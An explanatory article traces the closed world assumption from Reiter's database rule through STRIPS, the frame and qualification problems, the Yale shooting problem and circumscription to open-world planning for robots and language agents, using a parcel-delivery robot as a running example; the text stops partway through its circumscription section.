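# The closed world assumption from classical planning to open-ended AI agents

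## What does it mean to assume a closed world?

The closed world assumption is the rule that a simple statement counts as false if it does not follow from the record. People routinely apply it to timetables. A traveller who searches an airline's schedule and finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the airline does not fly that route, although the schedule does not list the routes the airline does not fly.

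The rule comes from 1970s database theory. Artificial intelligence researchers have since stretched the name to cover the broader practice of building a system for a problem whose objects, facts, actions and effects the designers settled before the system ran. A clearer name for this practice is *closed formulation*. A system can make either assumption without the other.

### The rule and its rival

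Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the rule its exact form. The flight example is Reiter's too: the missing entry is Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse. (Toulouse hosted the workshop where Reiter presented the paper, which may explain the choice of city.)

The rule applies to positive ground facts. A ground fact names particular things and contains no variables, so "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse" is one and "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals" is not. If the database offers no proof of a positive ground fact, the rule adds the fact's negation. Write DB for the database, P for any relation, c for any list of names and ⊬ for "does not prove". The system then answers questions from the enlarged set

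DB ∪ { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

The open world assumption uses DB alone. A statement that the database neither proves nor refutes is unknown.

Reiter shows the difference with a small school. It has four teachers (a, b, c, d), three students (A, B, C), and a table with four rows: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most readers would say c and d. Under the open world reading, the answer is nobody, because no row denies that c or d teaches B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts, and in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. Under the closed world rule, neither a person nor the computer has to list them. As long as the rule causes no contradiction, the computer can answer the question by taking all the teachers and removing those who provably teach B.

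In return, the rule requires complete knowledge of the domain. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not leave that row out, because the gap would then mean "no". Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, illustrate the problem with a small knowledge base about Marie Curie. When the question is whether Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed reading gives "no", which is correct, and the open reading gives "unknown". But the knowledge base also lacks her French citizenship and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the closed reading wrongly gives "no" for both. The open reading, meanwhile, can never give "no" over a knowledge base that holds only positive statements. Intermediate schemes, known as partial closure, therefore treat some parts of a record as complete and leave the rest open.

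Closed world conclusions are also provisional, since new information can overturn them, whereas in standard logic a new premise never cancels an old theorem. The section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook gives the example of a holiday resort. If nothing states that the resort is on a beach, a program infers that it is away from the beach. If that statement is added, the program no longer draws the inference. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. It lets people communicate briefly by mentioning only what departs from the default, but it relies on them to mention those departures.

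Most everyday database software uses the closed reading. In a short review of Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases*, published under the same title, Tomasz Imielinski (1999) credits Reiter with noticing that queries in SQL, the standard database language, already worked this way, and with supplying the missing axioms. Imielinski calls the two readings equally reasonable. That seems right for databases in general, but one reading usually suits a particular database better. The closed reading suits an airline's database of its own flights because the airline knows them all, while the open reading suits a database of Marie Curie's awards because nobody has a full list.

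### How the rule can contradict itself

A database whose only entry is "A or B" does not prove A, since B might be the true one, so the rule adds "not A". It does not prove B either, so the rule adds "not B". The database now implies that at least one of the two is true and that both are false. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the database would return "yes" to any question.

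Entries like this are ordinary. In another example from Reiter's paper, each of four people is known to be in one of two cities, but only two of them have a definite location. Under the open reading, the third person is in one city or the other, which is consistent with the entry. The closed world rule implies that this person is in neither city, which contradicts the entry.

Reiter proved that a consistent *Horn* database stays consistent under the closed world assumption. A database is Horn if every entry, written as a list of alternatives, contains at most one positive alternative. This large class includes most simple databases. Plain facts, rules with a single conclusion (such as "if a flight goes from Boston to Los Angeles, it serves meals") and pure prohibitions all meet the condition, but "A or B" does not, because it has two positive alternatives. If every entry has exactly one positive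 alternative, the database is called *definite*. Definite databases are always consistent, so they all stay consistent under the closed world assumption.

A construction by Maarten van Emden, which Reiter cites, helps explain why. It takes every possible world that fits the database and keeps only the facts that are true in all of them. For a timetable, the result is itself a possible world, with the listed flights and no others, and the closed world rule selects that world. For "A or B", the fitting worlds have only A, only B, or both. They have no fact in common, so the result is a world with neither A nor B, which does not fit the database.

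Every consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed world assumption, but so do some databases that aren't Horn. For example, adding the fact A to a database that contains only "A or B" removes the contradiction, because A can now be proved and the assumption denies only B. Reiter knew of no exact description of the databases that stay consistent.

### Two companion assumptions

People often credit the closed world assumption with more than it does, because two other assumptions tend to accompany it. *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists all three. *Domain closure* is the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The *unique name assumption* is that different names stand for different individuals. The third is the closed world assumption itself, which Reiter considered by far the hardest to formalize.

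Suppose the traveller with the timetable asks whether any flight connects Vancouver with Toulouse. The closed world rule implies that each flight named in the database does not: 103 does not, 203 does not, and so on. To conclude that no flight does, the traveller also needs to know that the database lists every flight, an assumption called domain closure. In the 1977 paper, domain closure was built in, because each type of thing, such as flights or cities, had a fixed set of names. Counting the flights from Toronto to Vancouver requires the assumption of unique names. Two flight numbers make two flights only if no aircraft flies under both numbers, which is false wherever airlines sell seats on each other's planes.

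A designer can drop one of these assumptions and keep the others. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* gives the example of a database with two named suppliers, Acme and Foo, and a placeholder for the unknown supplier of a certain part. In Reiter's later theory, the unique name assumption does not cover such placeholders, so the unknown supplier may be Acme, Foo, or a third company. The database therefore describes three possible worlds instead of one, and domain closure holds in all three.

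### The looser modern sense

Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues write in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023) that AI research on sequential decision-making "usually relies on the closed world assumption". They mean that designers know all relevant characteristics of the environment before deployment, a definition that does not involve proof or negation.

An experiment by Piotrowski and colleagues shows how far this is from Reiter's rule, which treats missing facts as false. They used CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. After several rounds, they changed the physics without informing the program, in one case setting the pole length to 1.1 and gravity to 12. The planning program's model was not missing a fact about gravity, but the value it had was now wrong. Piotrowski and colleagues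 call this kind of change a *novelty* and report that novelties can make a planning program fail catastrophically.

So a knowledge base may return "unknown" to half of all questions and still be a closed formulation, if its designers fixed in advance what anyone can ask about. A company can also run its payroll under Reiter's strict rule while adding new employees and new kinds of contract every week. Both senses require complete knowledge, which for Reiter covers the truth of every statement that the database's vocabulary can express, and in the looser sense extends to the vocabulary itself and to how the world responds to actions.

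### Five things a model can leave out

A robot has to carry a parcel from a mail room along a corridor to an office. It is a simpler relative of the delivery robot that Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 8.1*, use to teach planning. Its model contains three facts that can change: where the robot is (mail room, corridor or office), where the parcel is (one of those places or the robot's gripper), and whether the office door is locked. The robot can move to a neighbouring place, pick the parcel up and put it down. Four terms describe what it does:

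- A *state* is one complete setting of all the facts in the model. This model has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 of them, and together they form its *state space*.
- An *action* is a step the robot can take. The model gives its preconditions (to pick up the parcel, the robot must be where the parcel is) and its effects (the parcel is then in the gripper).
- A *plan* is a sequence of actions chosen in advance: pick up, move to the corridor, move to the office, put down.
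- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, so it also covers the case in which the parcel has ended up in the corridor.

According to Poole and Mackworth, the simplest kind of planning assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, that time moves in separate steps, and that no event outside the robot's control changes the state. The four-step plan cannot fail if these assumptions hold, the model is accurate, and the door is unlocked. In an actual building, it can fail because of things the model omits.

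| The model omits | In the parcel example |
| --- | --- |
| A fact | The caretaker locked the office at noon and nobody recorded it. |
| An object | A cleaning trolley stands across the corridor. The model has terms for the robot, the parcel, the door and three places, and for nothing else. |
| A property | The parcel contains glass. The model has no term for "fragile". |
| A condition or effect of an action | The gripper slips when its pads are wet. The robot's wheels leave marks on the carpet. |
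| A link to the world outside | A motion sensor in the corridor feeds the building's alarm, and after hours the robot's trip brings out a guard. |

Only the locked door falls under the strict closed world assumption. "The office is locked" can be expressed in the model but not proved from it, so the rule makes it false and the robot sets off for a door it cannot open. The trolley is a failure of domain closure. The other three lie outside Reiter's account of databases, and the term applies to them only in its looser sense.

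Several of these occur together in household robotics. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose model is only a partial abstraction of the true environment, which may contain objects, predicates (properties and relations) and effects that are missing from the model. When someone asks for a heated chicken burger, the robot may not know where the burger is, whether it is chicken, or how much time each press of the microwave's "+" button adds.

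Unstated conditions are just as common in software. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies language agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps by calling software tools and reading the results. In one example, an agent's strategy of saving its work to a certain folder succeeds only if the folder accepts new files, which the instructions don't state. Omitted effects cause a separate difficulty, because planners since STRIPS, an early robot planning program, have treated anything missing from an action's description as unchanged.

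The robot's task can affect things outside it and be affected by them. Someone can walk in and take the parcel, and the robot's movements can set off an alarm on another floor. These links also involve people and permissions. *Work Agents* (2026) uses "task world" for the objects, interfaces, rules and actors that matter to a task, and notes that a request may not state who is allowed to do what. In the parcel example, nobody told the robot whether it may enter the corridor at night.

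The five kinds partly overlap. Someone could describe the glass in the parcel as a missing property or as a missing effect of putting parcels down hard. Most omissions do no harm. The model also omits the colour of the corridor walls, and the robot still delivers the parcel. Singh and colleagues describe novelty as relative to the agent and the task, because a change that ruins one strategy can be irrelevant to another.

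### Uncertainty inside the model and situations outside it

Suppose the robot is in the mail room and its program has no information about the office door. Two of the 24 states fit everything else it has recorded. This is ordinary uncertainty, and probability theory handles it well. The program might give "locked" a probability of 0.3, send the robot to look, and revise the number by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state s after an observation o:

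P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / Σ P(o | s′) P(s′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every state s′ in the model, which here means 24 terms.

None of the 24 states includes a trolley. When the robot tries to enter the corridor, its sensors report that it is still in the mail room. If the model specifies that moves always succeed and the sensors never err, each term in the sum is zero and the formula gives no result. If the model allows for an occasional slipped wheel, the formula gives the wrong result, that the wheels slipped, and the robot tries again. More evidence cannot correct this, because it only redistributes probability among the same 24 states. This problem, in which the true environment is not among those the system considers possible, is usually called *misspecification*.

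Planners that track probabilities over states are therefore still closed formulations. Xiao and colleagues point out that people have to build such planners by hand, supplying the objects, attributes, action effects and starting probabilities. Their own system has a language model propose additions, for instance that there may be a plate in a certain refrigerator. The planner carries each proposal as true, false or unknown until the robot can check it. This turns an omission into ordinary uncertainty, but the system remains unprotected against things that neither the designers nor the language model proposed.

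A larger state space would not fix this either. If the model recorded the robot's position in exact metres, it would have infinitely many states but still would not include the trolley. Practice environments for language agents also show that a problem's size does not determine its openness. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates such environments, observes that an agent reading emails and calling online services faces an effectively infinite state space, because the text it may encounter has no bound. Yet each environment is finite, consisting essentially of a few small mock databases whose contents the designers load at the start.

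Openness also depends on whose model is meant. *OPINE-World* (2026) deals with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games in which the player gets a fixed set of controls but no explanation of the states, the rules, the goal or what the controls do. A later level may add a new object or a new kind of action. A game's developers know all of this, so nothing is missing from their model. *OPINE-World* calls the setting open "from the learner's perspective".

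*Work Agents* arranges task worlds on a scale, from those that come complete with the request to those an agent must discover as it works. A task in which the agent is given the names of all relevant files is at the closed end. Further along is WebArena, a test environment in which the agent has to find information by navigating working websites. In AppWorld, another test environment, the information is spread over several applications, and the agent must work out which of them hold the relevant records before it can act.

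## How did STRIPS deal with everything an action leaves unchanged?

When the parcel robot moves from the mail room into the corridor, the lock on the office door stays as it was. A person would take this for granted, but a program that plans by logical proof must be given this fact or a way to derive it, because a statement about the door before the move implies nothing about the door afterwards.

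STRIPS assumed that anything an action's description does not mention stays as it was. This is the *persistence assumption*, often called the STRIPS assumption. According to *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, it is based on the idea that a single action leaves most things unchanged. People sometimes confuse it with the closed world assumption because both involve drawing a conclusion from something missing. The closed world assumption treats a fact missing from the record as false, while the persistence assumption keeps the existing value of any fact that an action's description does not mention.

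### The telephone call

The problem came out of an attempt to plan by pure deduction. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out a notation called the *situation calculus*. A *situation* is the state of the whole world at one moment, and a *fluent* is a fact that can change from one situation to another. The term result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s. An action's effect can then be written as an ordinary logical sentence. In one of their examples, if p is at a safe in situation s and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p uses the key.

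To plan, a program looks for actions after which it can prove that the goal holds.

McCarthy and Hayes tried this on a telephone call. Person p wants to talk to person q, and plans to look up q's number and dial it. The premises seem to cover everything. At the start, p has a telephone and a phone book, q's number is in the book, and q is at home. Looking up a number gives p the number. If p has a telephone and q is at home, dialling q's number puts the two in conversation.

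The conclusion does not follow because the premises place q at home only in the starting situation, and p dials after looking up the number. No premise establishes that q is still at home then or that p still has the telephone. Logically, the lookup could have made q leave. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding a premise they called "quite ad hoc", that looking up a number changes neither q's location nor p's possession of the telephone.

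Stating what each action leaves unchanged also scales badly. With n actions and m fluents, they calculated, a designer might have to write mn such statements, so 10 actions and 50 fluents could need up to 500. The true number is a little lower because each action changes something. If each changes two fluents, 480 statements remain. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the count at about 2mn in their lecture slides, because "stays true" and "stays false" can need separate statements. Their examples show how pointless most of these statements are: an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada.

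The *frame problem*, in its technical sense, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. (Philosophers later used the name for a broader puzzle about relevance.) If the facts are listed, somebody has to write the statements and the program has to reason with them. Cordell Green's QA3, a theorem prover that planned in the situation calculus, had both problems. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives one of the sentences QA3 needed, which says that objects stay where they are when the robot goes somewhere. Each time the search tried another robot movement, the program might have to prove again that a certain box had not moved.

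McCarthy and Hayes suggested two ways to handle what an action leaves unchanged. One was to attach fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume the rest unchanged. The other was to add rules about what *normally* happens. STRIPS is close to the frame proposal, while the rules about normality led to a long and troubled line of work in logic.

### Preconditions, delete lists and add lists

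STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) made plans for a robot called Shakey. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that they were frustrated by the frame problem and needed a planner that worked, so they turned to "ad hoc" descriptions of actions.

In the published version, by Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the program's model of the world is a set of logical formulas. Each action has an *operator*, which gives the action's preconditions, a *delete list* of formulas to remove from the model and an *add list* of formulas to put in. One of the parcel robot's operators could look like this:

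**PickUp(x)**: the robot picks up the parcel at place x

- Preconditions: RobotAt(x), ParcelAt(x)
- Delete list: ParcelAt(x)
- Add list: ParcelAt(gripper)

A second operator, Move(x, y), requires that the robot is at x and that x is next to y. It deletes RobotAt(x) and adds RobotAt(y). The first two steps of the delivery then run as follows:

| Step | Deleted | Added | Model afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
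| Start | | | RobotAt(mail room), ParcelAt(mail room), Unlocked(office) |
| PickUp(mail room) | ParcelAt(mail room) | ParcelAt(gripper) | RobotAt(mail room), ParcelAt(gripper), Unlocked(office) |
| Move(mail room, corridor) | RobotAt(mail room) | RobotAt(corridor) | RobotAt(corridor), ParcelAt(gripper), Unlocked(office) |

Unlocked(office) stays true through both steps because it appears in neither operator. Ten actions need ten operators and no statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Fikes and Nilsson expected most formulas to describe walls, doors and other things that never change, so to save the computer work, STRIPS stored each formula only once. For every later model, it kept only lists of the formulas removed from the original and those added.

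The convention gives correct results only if the designer chooses the facts carefully. When a robot carries a parcel out of the mail room, the parcel is still in the gripper but no longer in the mail room, so a model that recorded the parcel's room would need a Move operator that updated it. STRIPS had a partial remedy for facts that depend on other facts. If it deduced from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it stored that conclusion with the two positions and stopped using it once either position was no longer in the model.

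To find a plan, STRIPS first tried to prove the goal from the current model. When the proof failed, it looked for an operator whose add list would let the unfinished proof continue. For the goal ParcelAt(office), that operator is putting the parcel down in the office. Its preconditions, that the robot is in the office and the parcel is in the gripper, became the next goals, and STRIPS repeated the process until it reached goals it could prove from the initial model. It used theorem proving only within individual models and a separate search to move between them.

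STRIPS improved on Green's system, QA3. It easily found a four-step plan for gathering three boxes in one place, while QA3 had solved only a simpler, two-step version. In three tests set in a corridor with four rooms, STRIPS used 66 to 123 seconds of computing time, and theorem proving took roughly three quarters or more of that time.

In one test, STRIPS had to plan how to turn on a light switch high on a wall. Its plan was to climb onto a box and off again, which was unnecessary, then push the box to the switch and climb on it. This plan was correct for the robot that the operators described, but the real robot, Shakey, could neither climb boxes nor operate switches.

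### The original STRIPS did not treat missing facts as false

The form of STRIPS that later became standard represents a state as a list of simple facts and treats everything else as false. STRIPS is often described this way, but the description doesn't fit the 1971 program.

The original could hold any formula of first-order logic, including "A or B" and general rules, and an operator was applicable only if the theorem prover could derive its preconditions. Fikes and Nilsson suggest including this rule in a model:

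∀u ∀x ∀y ( AT(u, x) ∧ x ≠ y → ¬AT(u, y) )

The rule is that an object in one place is not in a different place. If missing facts counted as false, this rule would be redundant, because AT(box, corridor) would be false whenever it was not listed. The delete list is further evidence that missing facts did not count as false. Nilsson and Fikes explain that it removes formulas that are no longer true, or that "we cannot be sure" are true, so a deletion could leave a fact unknown.

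Suppose the parcel robot can enter the office only if the door is not locked, and the model contains nothing about the lock. Under the closed world assumption, a planner treats the door as unlocked and sends the robot there, although the caretaker may have locked it. The original STRIPS cannot prove ¬Locked(office), so it does not use the action, and if the door is in fact unlocked, it misses a plan that would have worked.

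Foo, Peppas and Zhang, in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*, describe the later propositional form. A state is a set of ground atoms, which are the positive ground facts of Reiter's rule. The closed world assumption makes every other atom false, so every state is complete. This form cannot express uncertainty about whether a door is locked, but a planner can check a precondition by looking it up in the state. Designers may not have given up much in practice. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, understood that the preconditions people actually used were simple enough to need little theorem proving.

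Researchers now usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which includes this propositional form as its STRIPS fragment. *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, defines the fragment exactly in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their version, a fact that an action deletes and does not add back is false afterwards, whereas the original STRIPS left its truth open. A fact missing from the state stays false until some action adds it, so the persistence assumption now also covers negative facts.

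### When STRIPS can be trusted

The original program accepted any formula, so its model could become contradictory. For example, the parcel model could include ¬RobotAt(office), which is true at the start. When the robot moves from the corridor into the office, the operator deletes RobotAt(corridor) and adds RobotAt(office). The negative sentence is not on the delete list, so it stays in the model alongside RobotAt(office). A theorem prover can derive any precondition from that contradiction.

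The designer's only mistake was adding something true. McCarthy credits the general point to Vladimir Lifschitz and calls the problem a defect of every system that updates its knowledge other than by deduction.

In 1987 Lifschitz also worked out conditions under which STRIPS is *sound*, meaning that its models stay true to the world. The starting model must be true. In addition, whenever an operator's preconditions hold:

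- the robot can actually carry out the action;
- every atomic fact that was true and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards;
- everything on the add list is true afterwards.

Finally, any non-atomic formula in the starting model or on an add list must be true in every possible state. "An object in one place is not in a different place" is allowed because it is always true, but "The robot is not in the office" is ruled out because it is true only in some states. If all the conditions hold, the robot can carry out any plan that STRIPS accepts, and every formula in the final model is true of the resulting state.

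Fikes and Nilsson accepted in their retrospective that their treatment of the frame problem had been "vague and flawed", and that it took many years for someone to make it precise. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, part of the Isabelle work on PDDL, now contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with an added step that applies the closed world assumption to each model.

This guarantee depends on showing that each operator matches its action under Lifschitz's conditions. The Isabelle proof for PDDL defines each action from its own operator, so the two match by definition. The proof therefore holds for every well-formed PDDL problem, but it doesn't show that the operators accurately describe physical actions, such as a robot gripping an object that might slip.

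### The Yale shooting problem

STRIPS implemented persistence as a procedure for editing a database. Many logicians wanted it inside the logic, where a program could also reason about incomplete knowledge and about the past. The natural tool was non-monotonic logic, with its provisional conclusions. One rule would replace all 500 statements of non-change:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))

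A fluent f that holds before action a also holds after it, unless the case is *abnormal* (Ab). The logic then limits abnormality to what the other premises require, which amounts to minimising change.

Hanks and McDermott (1986; revised for a journal in 1987) tested the idea in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Someone waits, then fires the gun at Fred, and the problem is to work out whether he is dead at the end.

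In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. This involves one abnormality, because Fred's being alive doesn't persist through the shot. In another history, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, which is also one abnormality, and the shot does nothing. Neither history includes an unnecessary change, so the rule doesn't favor either one. The logic therefore supports only the conclusion that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded.

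Minimising change didn't prove that Fred survives, but it failed to rule out the absurd second history, so its conclusion was much weaker than the one Hanks and McDermott had intended. They found the same failure in every logic they used and however they represented time. The rule counts changes regardless of what causes them, whereas people reject the second history because waiting does not unload guns.

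Reasoning backwards has the same problem. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* describes a "murder mystery" in which nobody knows whether the gun was loaded. Fred is alive, someone fires and then waits, and Fred is dead. The obvious inference is that the gun was loaded, but minimising change does not support it, because Fred dying for no reason during the wait would also involve only one abnormality.

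### Reiter's successor state axioms

Another approach is to list, for each kind of change, the actions that can cause it. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* credits this idea to Andrew Haas. For example, if a robot was holding an object before an action and isn't afterwards, the action must have been putting the object down. The robot must therefore still be holding the object after opening a door, and no default rule is needed to conclude this.

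Raymond Reiter, who had given the closed world assumption its exact form, turned this into a general recipe. For each fluent F, Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, collects all the effects on F into one *successor state axiom*:

Poss(a, s) → [ F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) ) ]

Here do(a, s) is the situation after action a, and Poss(a, s) means that a is possible in s. The formula γ⁺ covers every case in which a makes F true, and γ⁻ every case in which a makes F false. In words, F is true after an action exactly if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the parcel robot, and leaving out the condition that the action is possible, one such axiom is:

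InGripper(do(a, s)) ≡ a = pickup ∨ ( InGripper(s) ∧ a ≠ putdown )

The Yale story needs two:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ ( Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload )

Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬( a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s) )

Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when the shot is fired, and Fred dies. In the murder mystery, Fred is alive before the shot and dead at the end. Only shooting with a loaded gun can end his life, so the gun was loaded. Both conclusions follow by ordinary deduction.

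With 10 actions and 50 fluents, a designer writes 50 successor state axioms and 10 precondition axioms, one for each action, instead of up to 500 statements of non-change. The designer also has to state that differently named actions are different. The precondition axioms define Poss, so a program can use them to check whether each action in a plan is possible in the situation that the earlier actions have produced, which Brachman and Levesque call legality. Writing these axioms requires someone to list all of an action's preconditions, and the difficulty of doing so is called the qualification problem.

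Reiter's "exactly if" depends on a completeness assumption, that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every way the fluent can change. Brachman and Levesque likewise start by assuming that whoever builds the knowledge base has written down all the effects. This resembles the closed world assumption, applied to causes instead of facts. If no action in the model locks the office, the program can prove that the office cannot become locked, even while a caretaker is locking it. The paper's full title includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". The simple method works for actions with definite, direct effects, but needs more work where one change causes others.

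Reiter's axiom and STRIPS have much the same structure. McCarthy had captured a version of STRIPS in a single axiom about its database, under which a proposition is in the database after a possible action if the action added it, or if it was there before and the action did not delete it. Reiter's axioms describe the world rather than the database, so they also work when the starting state is only partly known. If nobody knows whether the office is locked, a program can still prove that the robot's move leaves the lock as it was.

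STRIPS still has a speed advantage over successor state axioms. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) argues that these axioms solve the representational part of the frame problem (how much a designer must write) but not the inferential part (how much a program must compute). Following 50 fluents through a 20-step plan takes 1,000 applications of the axioms, most of which only show that a fluent has not changed. STRIPS edits a few entries per step and leaves the rest alone. Thielscher's fluent calculus aims to avoid the extra computation within logic, using axioms that update the state as a whole.

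### What classical planning takes as given

The research tradition that grew out of STRIPS is called *classical planning*. In its usual form, a problem has a finite set of states, one starting state, a set of goal states and a set of actions. Each action can be taken only in certain states, and taking it in one of them leads to exactly one next state. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. Finding one can still take an enormous amount of computation.

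For the parcel robot, this means that there are only 24 states and that the planner knows from the start whether the office is locked. The gripper never slips, and no one else changes anything while the robot is at work. The robot is therefore omniscient and needs no sensing, according to *How Represent Actions?*, a university lecture slide. Fikes and Nilsson add that STRIPS treated actions as instantaneous and allowed only one at a time. They suggest that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for any early progress.

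STRIPS's designers knew from working with the robot Shakey that the system's assumptions were false. After a step, the real state often differed from the planned one, because the model was wrong or the robot's movements were inexact. So they gave STRIPS an *execution monitor*. For each point in a plan, the monitor worked out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must hold there for the remaining steps to succeed. After each action, it checked whether the goal already held, then checked the kernels from last to first and resumed the plan from the first one it found to be true. If none was true, it called for a new plan.

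This works well when the gripper slips. If the robot fails to pick up the parcel, the kernel from before the pick-up still holds, and the robot tries again. If the robot is already in the corridor when its sensors show the parcel back on the mail room floor, no kernel holds, and STRIPS makes a new plan. But the monitor treated sensor reports as correct, and it could check only facts that the model had terms for. If a cleaning trolley that the model has no term for blocks the corridor, the robot stays in the mail room, holding the parcel. The kernel from before the move still holds, so the monitor sends the robot into the trolley again.

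## Why did solving the frame problem leave the world closed?

Reiter's successor state axioms settle what an action changes and what it leaves alone, provided that somebody has already listed every relevant cause. Brachman and Levesque use breakage as an example. A fragile object breaks if the robot drops it, any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it, and a repair mends a broken object. Leaving out the condition that the action is possible, the axiom is:

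Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡ ( a = drop(x) ∧ Fragile(x) ) ∨ ∃b ( a = explode(b) ∧ NextTo(b, x, s) ) ∨ ( Broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x) )

Suppose the designer later gives the robot a hammer, adds the action hit(x) and forgets to update this axiom. The robot hits a vase. None of the three alternatives applies, so the program can prove that the vase is still in one piece. Without the assumption that the list is complete, the program could not have proved whether the vase was broken, because facts about dropping and exploding imply nothing about hitting.

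*Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes this as a trade-off. Reiter's method avoids huge numbers of axioms about what stays the same, but the few it uses are "hugely and implausibly bold". They require, for example, that the designer knows every possible cause of an effect, or that the program knows every event actually taking place. In the vase example, the second assumption means that nobody else has come in with a hammer.

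### The qualification problem

An action's preconditions raise the same difficulty as its effects. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to write down what everybody knows about boats. If things enter a boat at one point on the shore, the boat travels to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point. This is false as a strict rule for planning a crossing, since a rowboat may have a leak or no oars. Adding those two conditions is not enough, because a critic can still insist that the exhaust stack of a diesel boat must not take a direct hit from a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

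McCarthy gave the name *qualification problem* to the fact that no list of the conditions an action needs in order to work is ever complete. A planner with a short list accepts plans that fail. But each added condition is something else the planner has to prove. If the rule requires a clear exhaust stack, the planner must prove that the stack is clear before it can conclude anything about the crossing. As the list grows, it can accept hardly any plans, because it hasn't been given the facts it needs to prove every condition.

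*Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1980) uses a well-known puzzle as its illustration. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and if the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them. AI researchers liked a compact version by Saul Amarel, which describes each state with three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331. If one missionary and one cannibal row across, the state becomes 220, and after eleven crossings it can reach 000. There are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states to search.

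McCarthy asked what justifies the step from the English puzzle to the digits. He imagined a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle has no bridge, the solver correctly replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge". If the puzzler rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When shown the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

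McCarthy considered it cheating to repair the puzzle by adding that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve it without these additions. He suspected that the only wording without loopholes might amount to Amarel's representation written out in English.

The bridge is an object the puzzle does not list, so ruling it out requires domain closure. The leak is an unlisted condition on rowing. Neither can come up in Amarel's form, because no digit stands for a bridge or a leak. The person who translated the puzzle into that form therefore closed its world before any search for a plan began.

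McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that a program should give the bridge a low probability. People settle on the ordinary reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they do not yet have a set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. The parcel robot's probabilistic program had the same limit, because none of its 24 states included a trolley.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's proposed remedy was *circumscription*, a formal way to conjecture that the things which must have a certain property, given the known facts, are the only things that have it. *The Formalism of Circumscription*, from the same 1980 paper, gives the definition. Let A(P) be the known facts, which mention a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same facts with another property Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P means adding, for every Φ that the language can express:

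[ A(Φ) ∧ ∀x ( Φ(x) → P(x) ) ] → ∀x ( P(x) → Φ(x) )

In words, if Φ fits all the facts about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing else has P.

Suppose the facts are that a, b and c are blocks, and let Φ(x) mean "x is a, b or c". Φ fits the facts because a, b and c all satisfy it. Everything that satisfies Φ is also a block. Both conditions on the left of the formula therefore hold, and the right-hand side follows, which says that every block is a, b or c. If someone adds the fact that d is a block, Φ no longer fits the facts (unless d is another name for a, b or c), and the conclusion no longer follows.

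Circumscription also handles entries like "a is a block or b is a block", which led to a contradiction under Reiter's rule. It derives that either a is the only block or b is. This is consistent, but it rules out both being blocks. The same reasoning would wrongly conclude that a coin lying across two squares of a chessboard is on only one of them.

For the boat, the procedure is easiest to follow in terms of possible worlds:

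1. The designer writes a rule with an open-ended exception: people can cross in the boat unless something prevents it.
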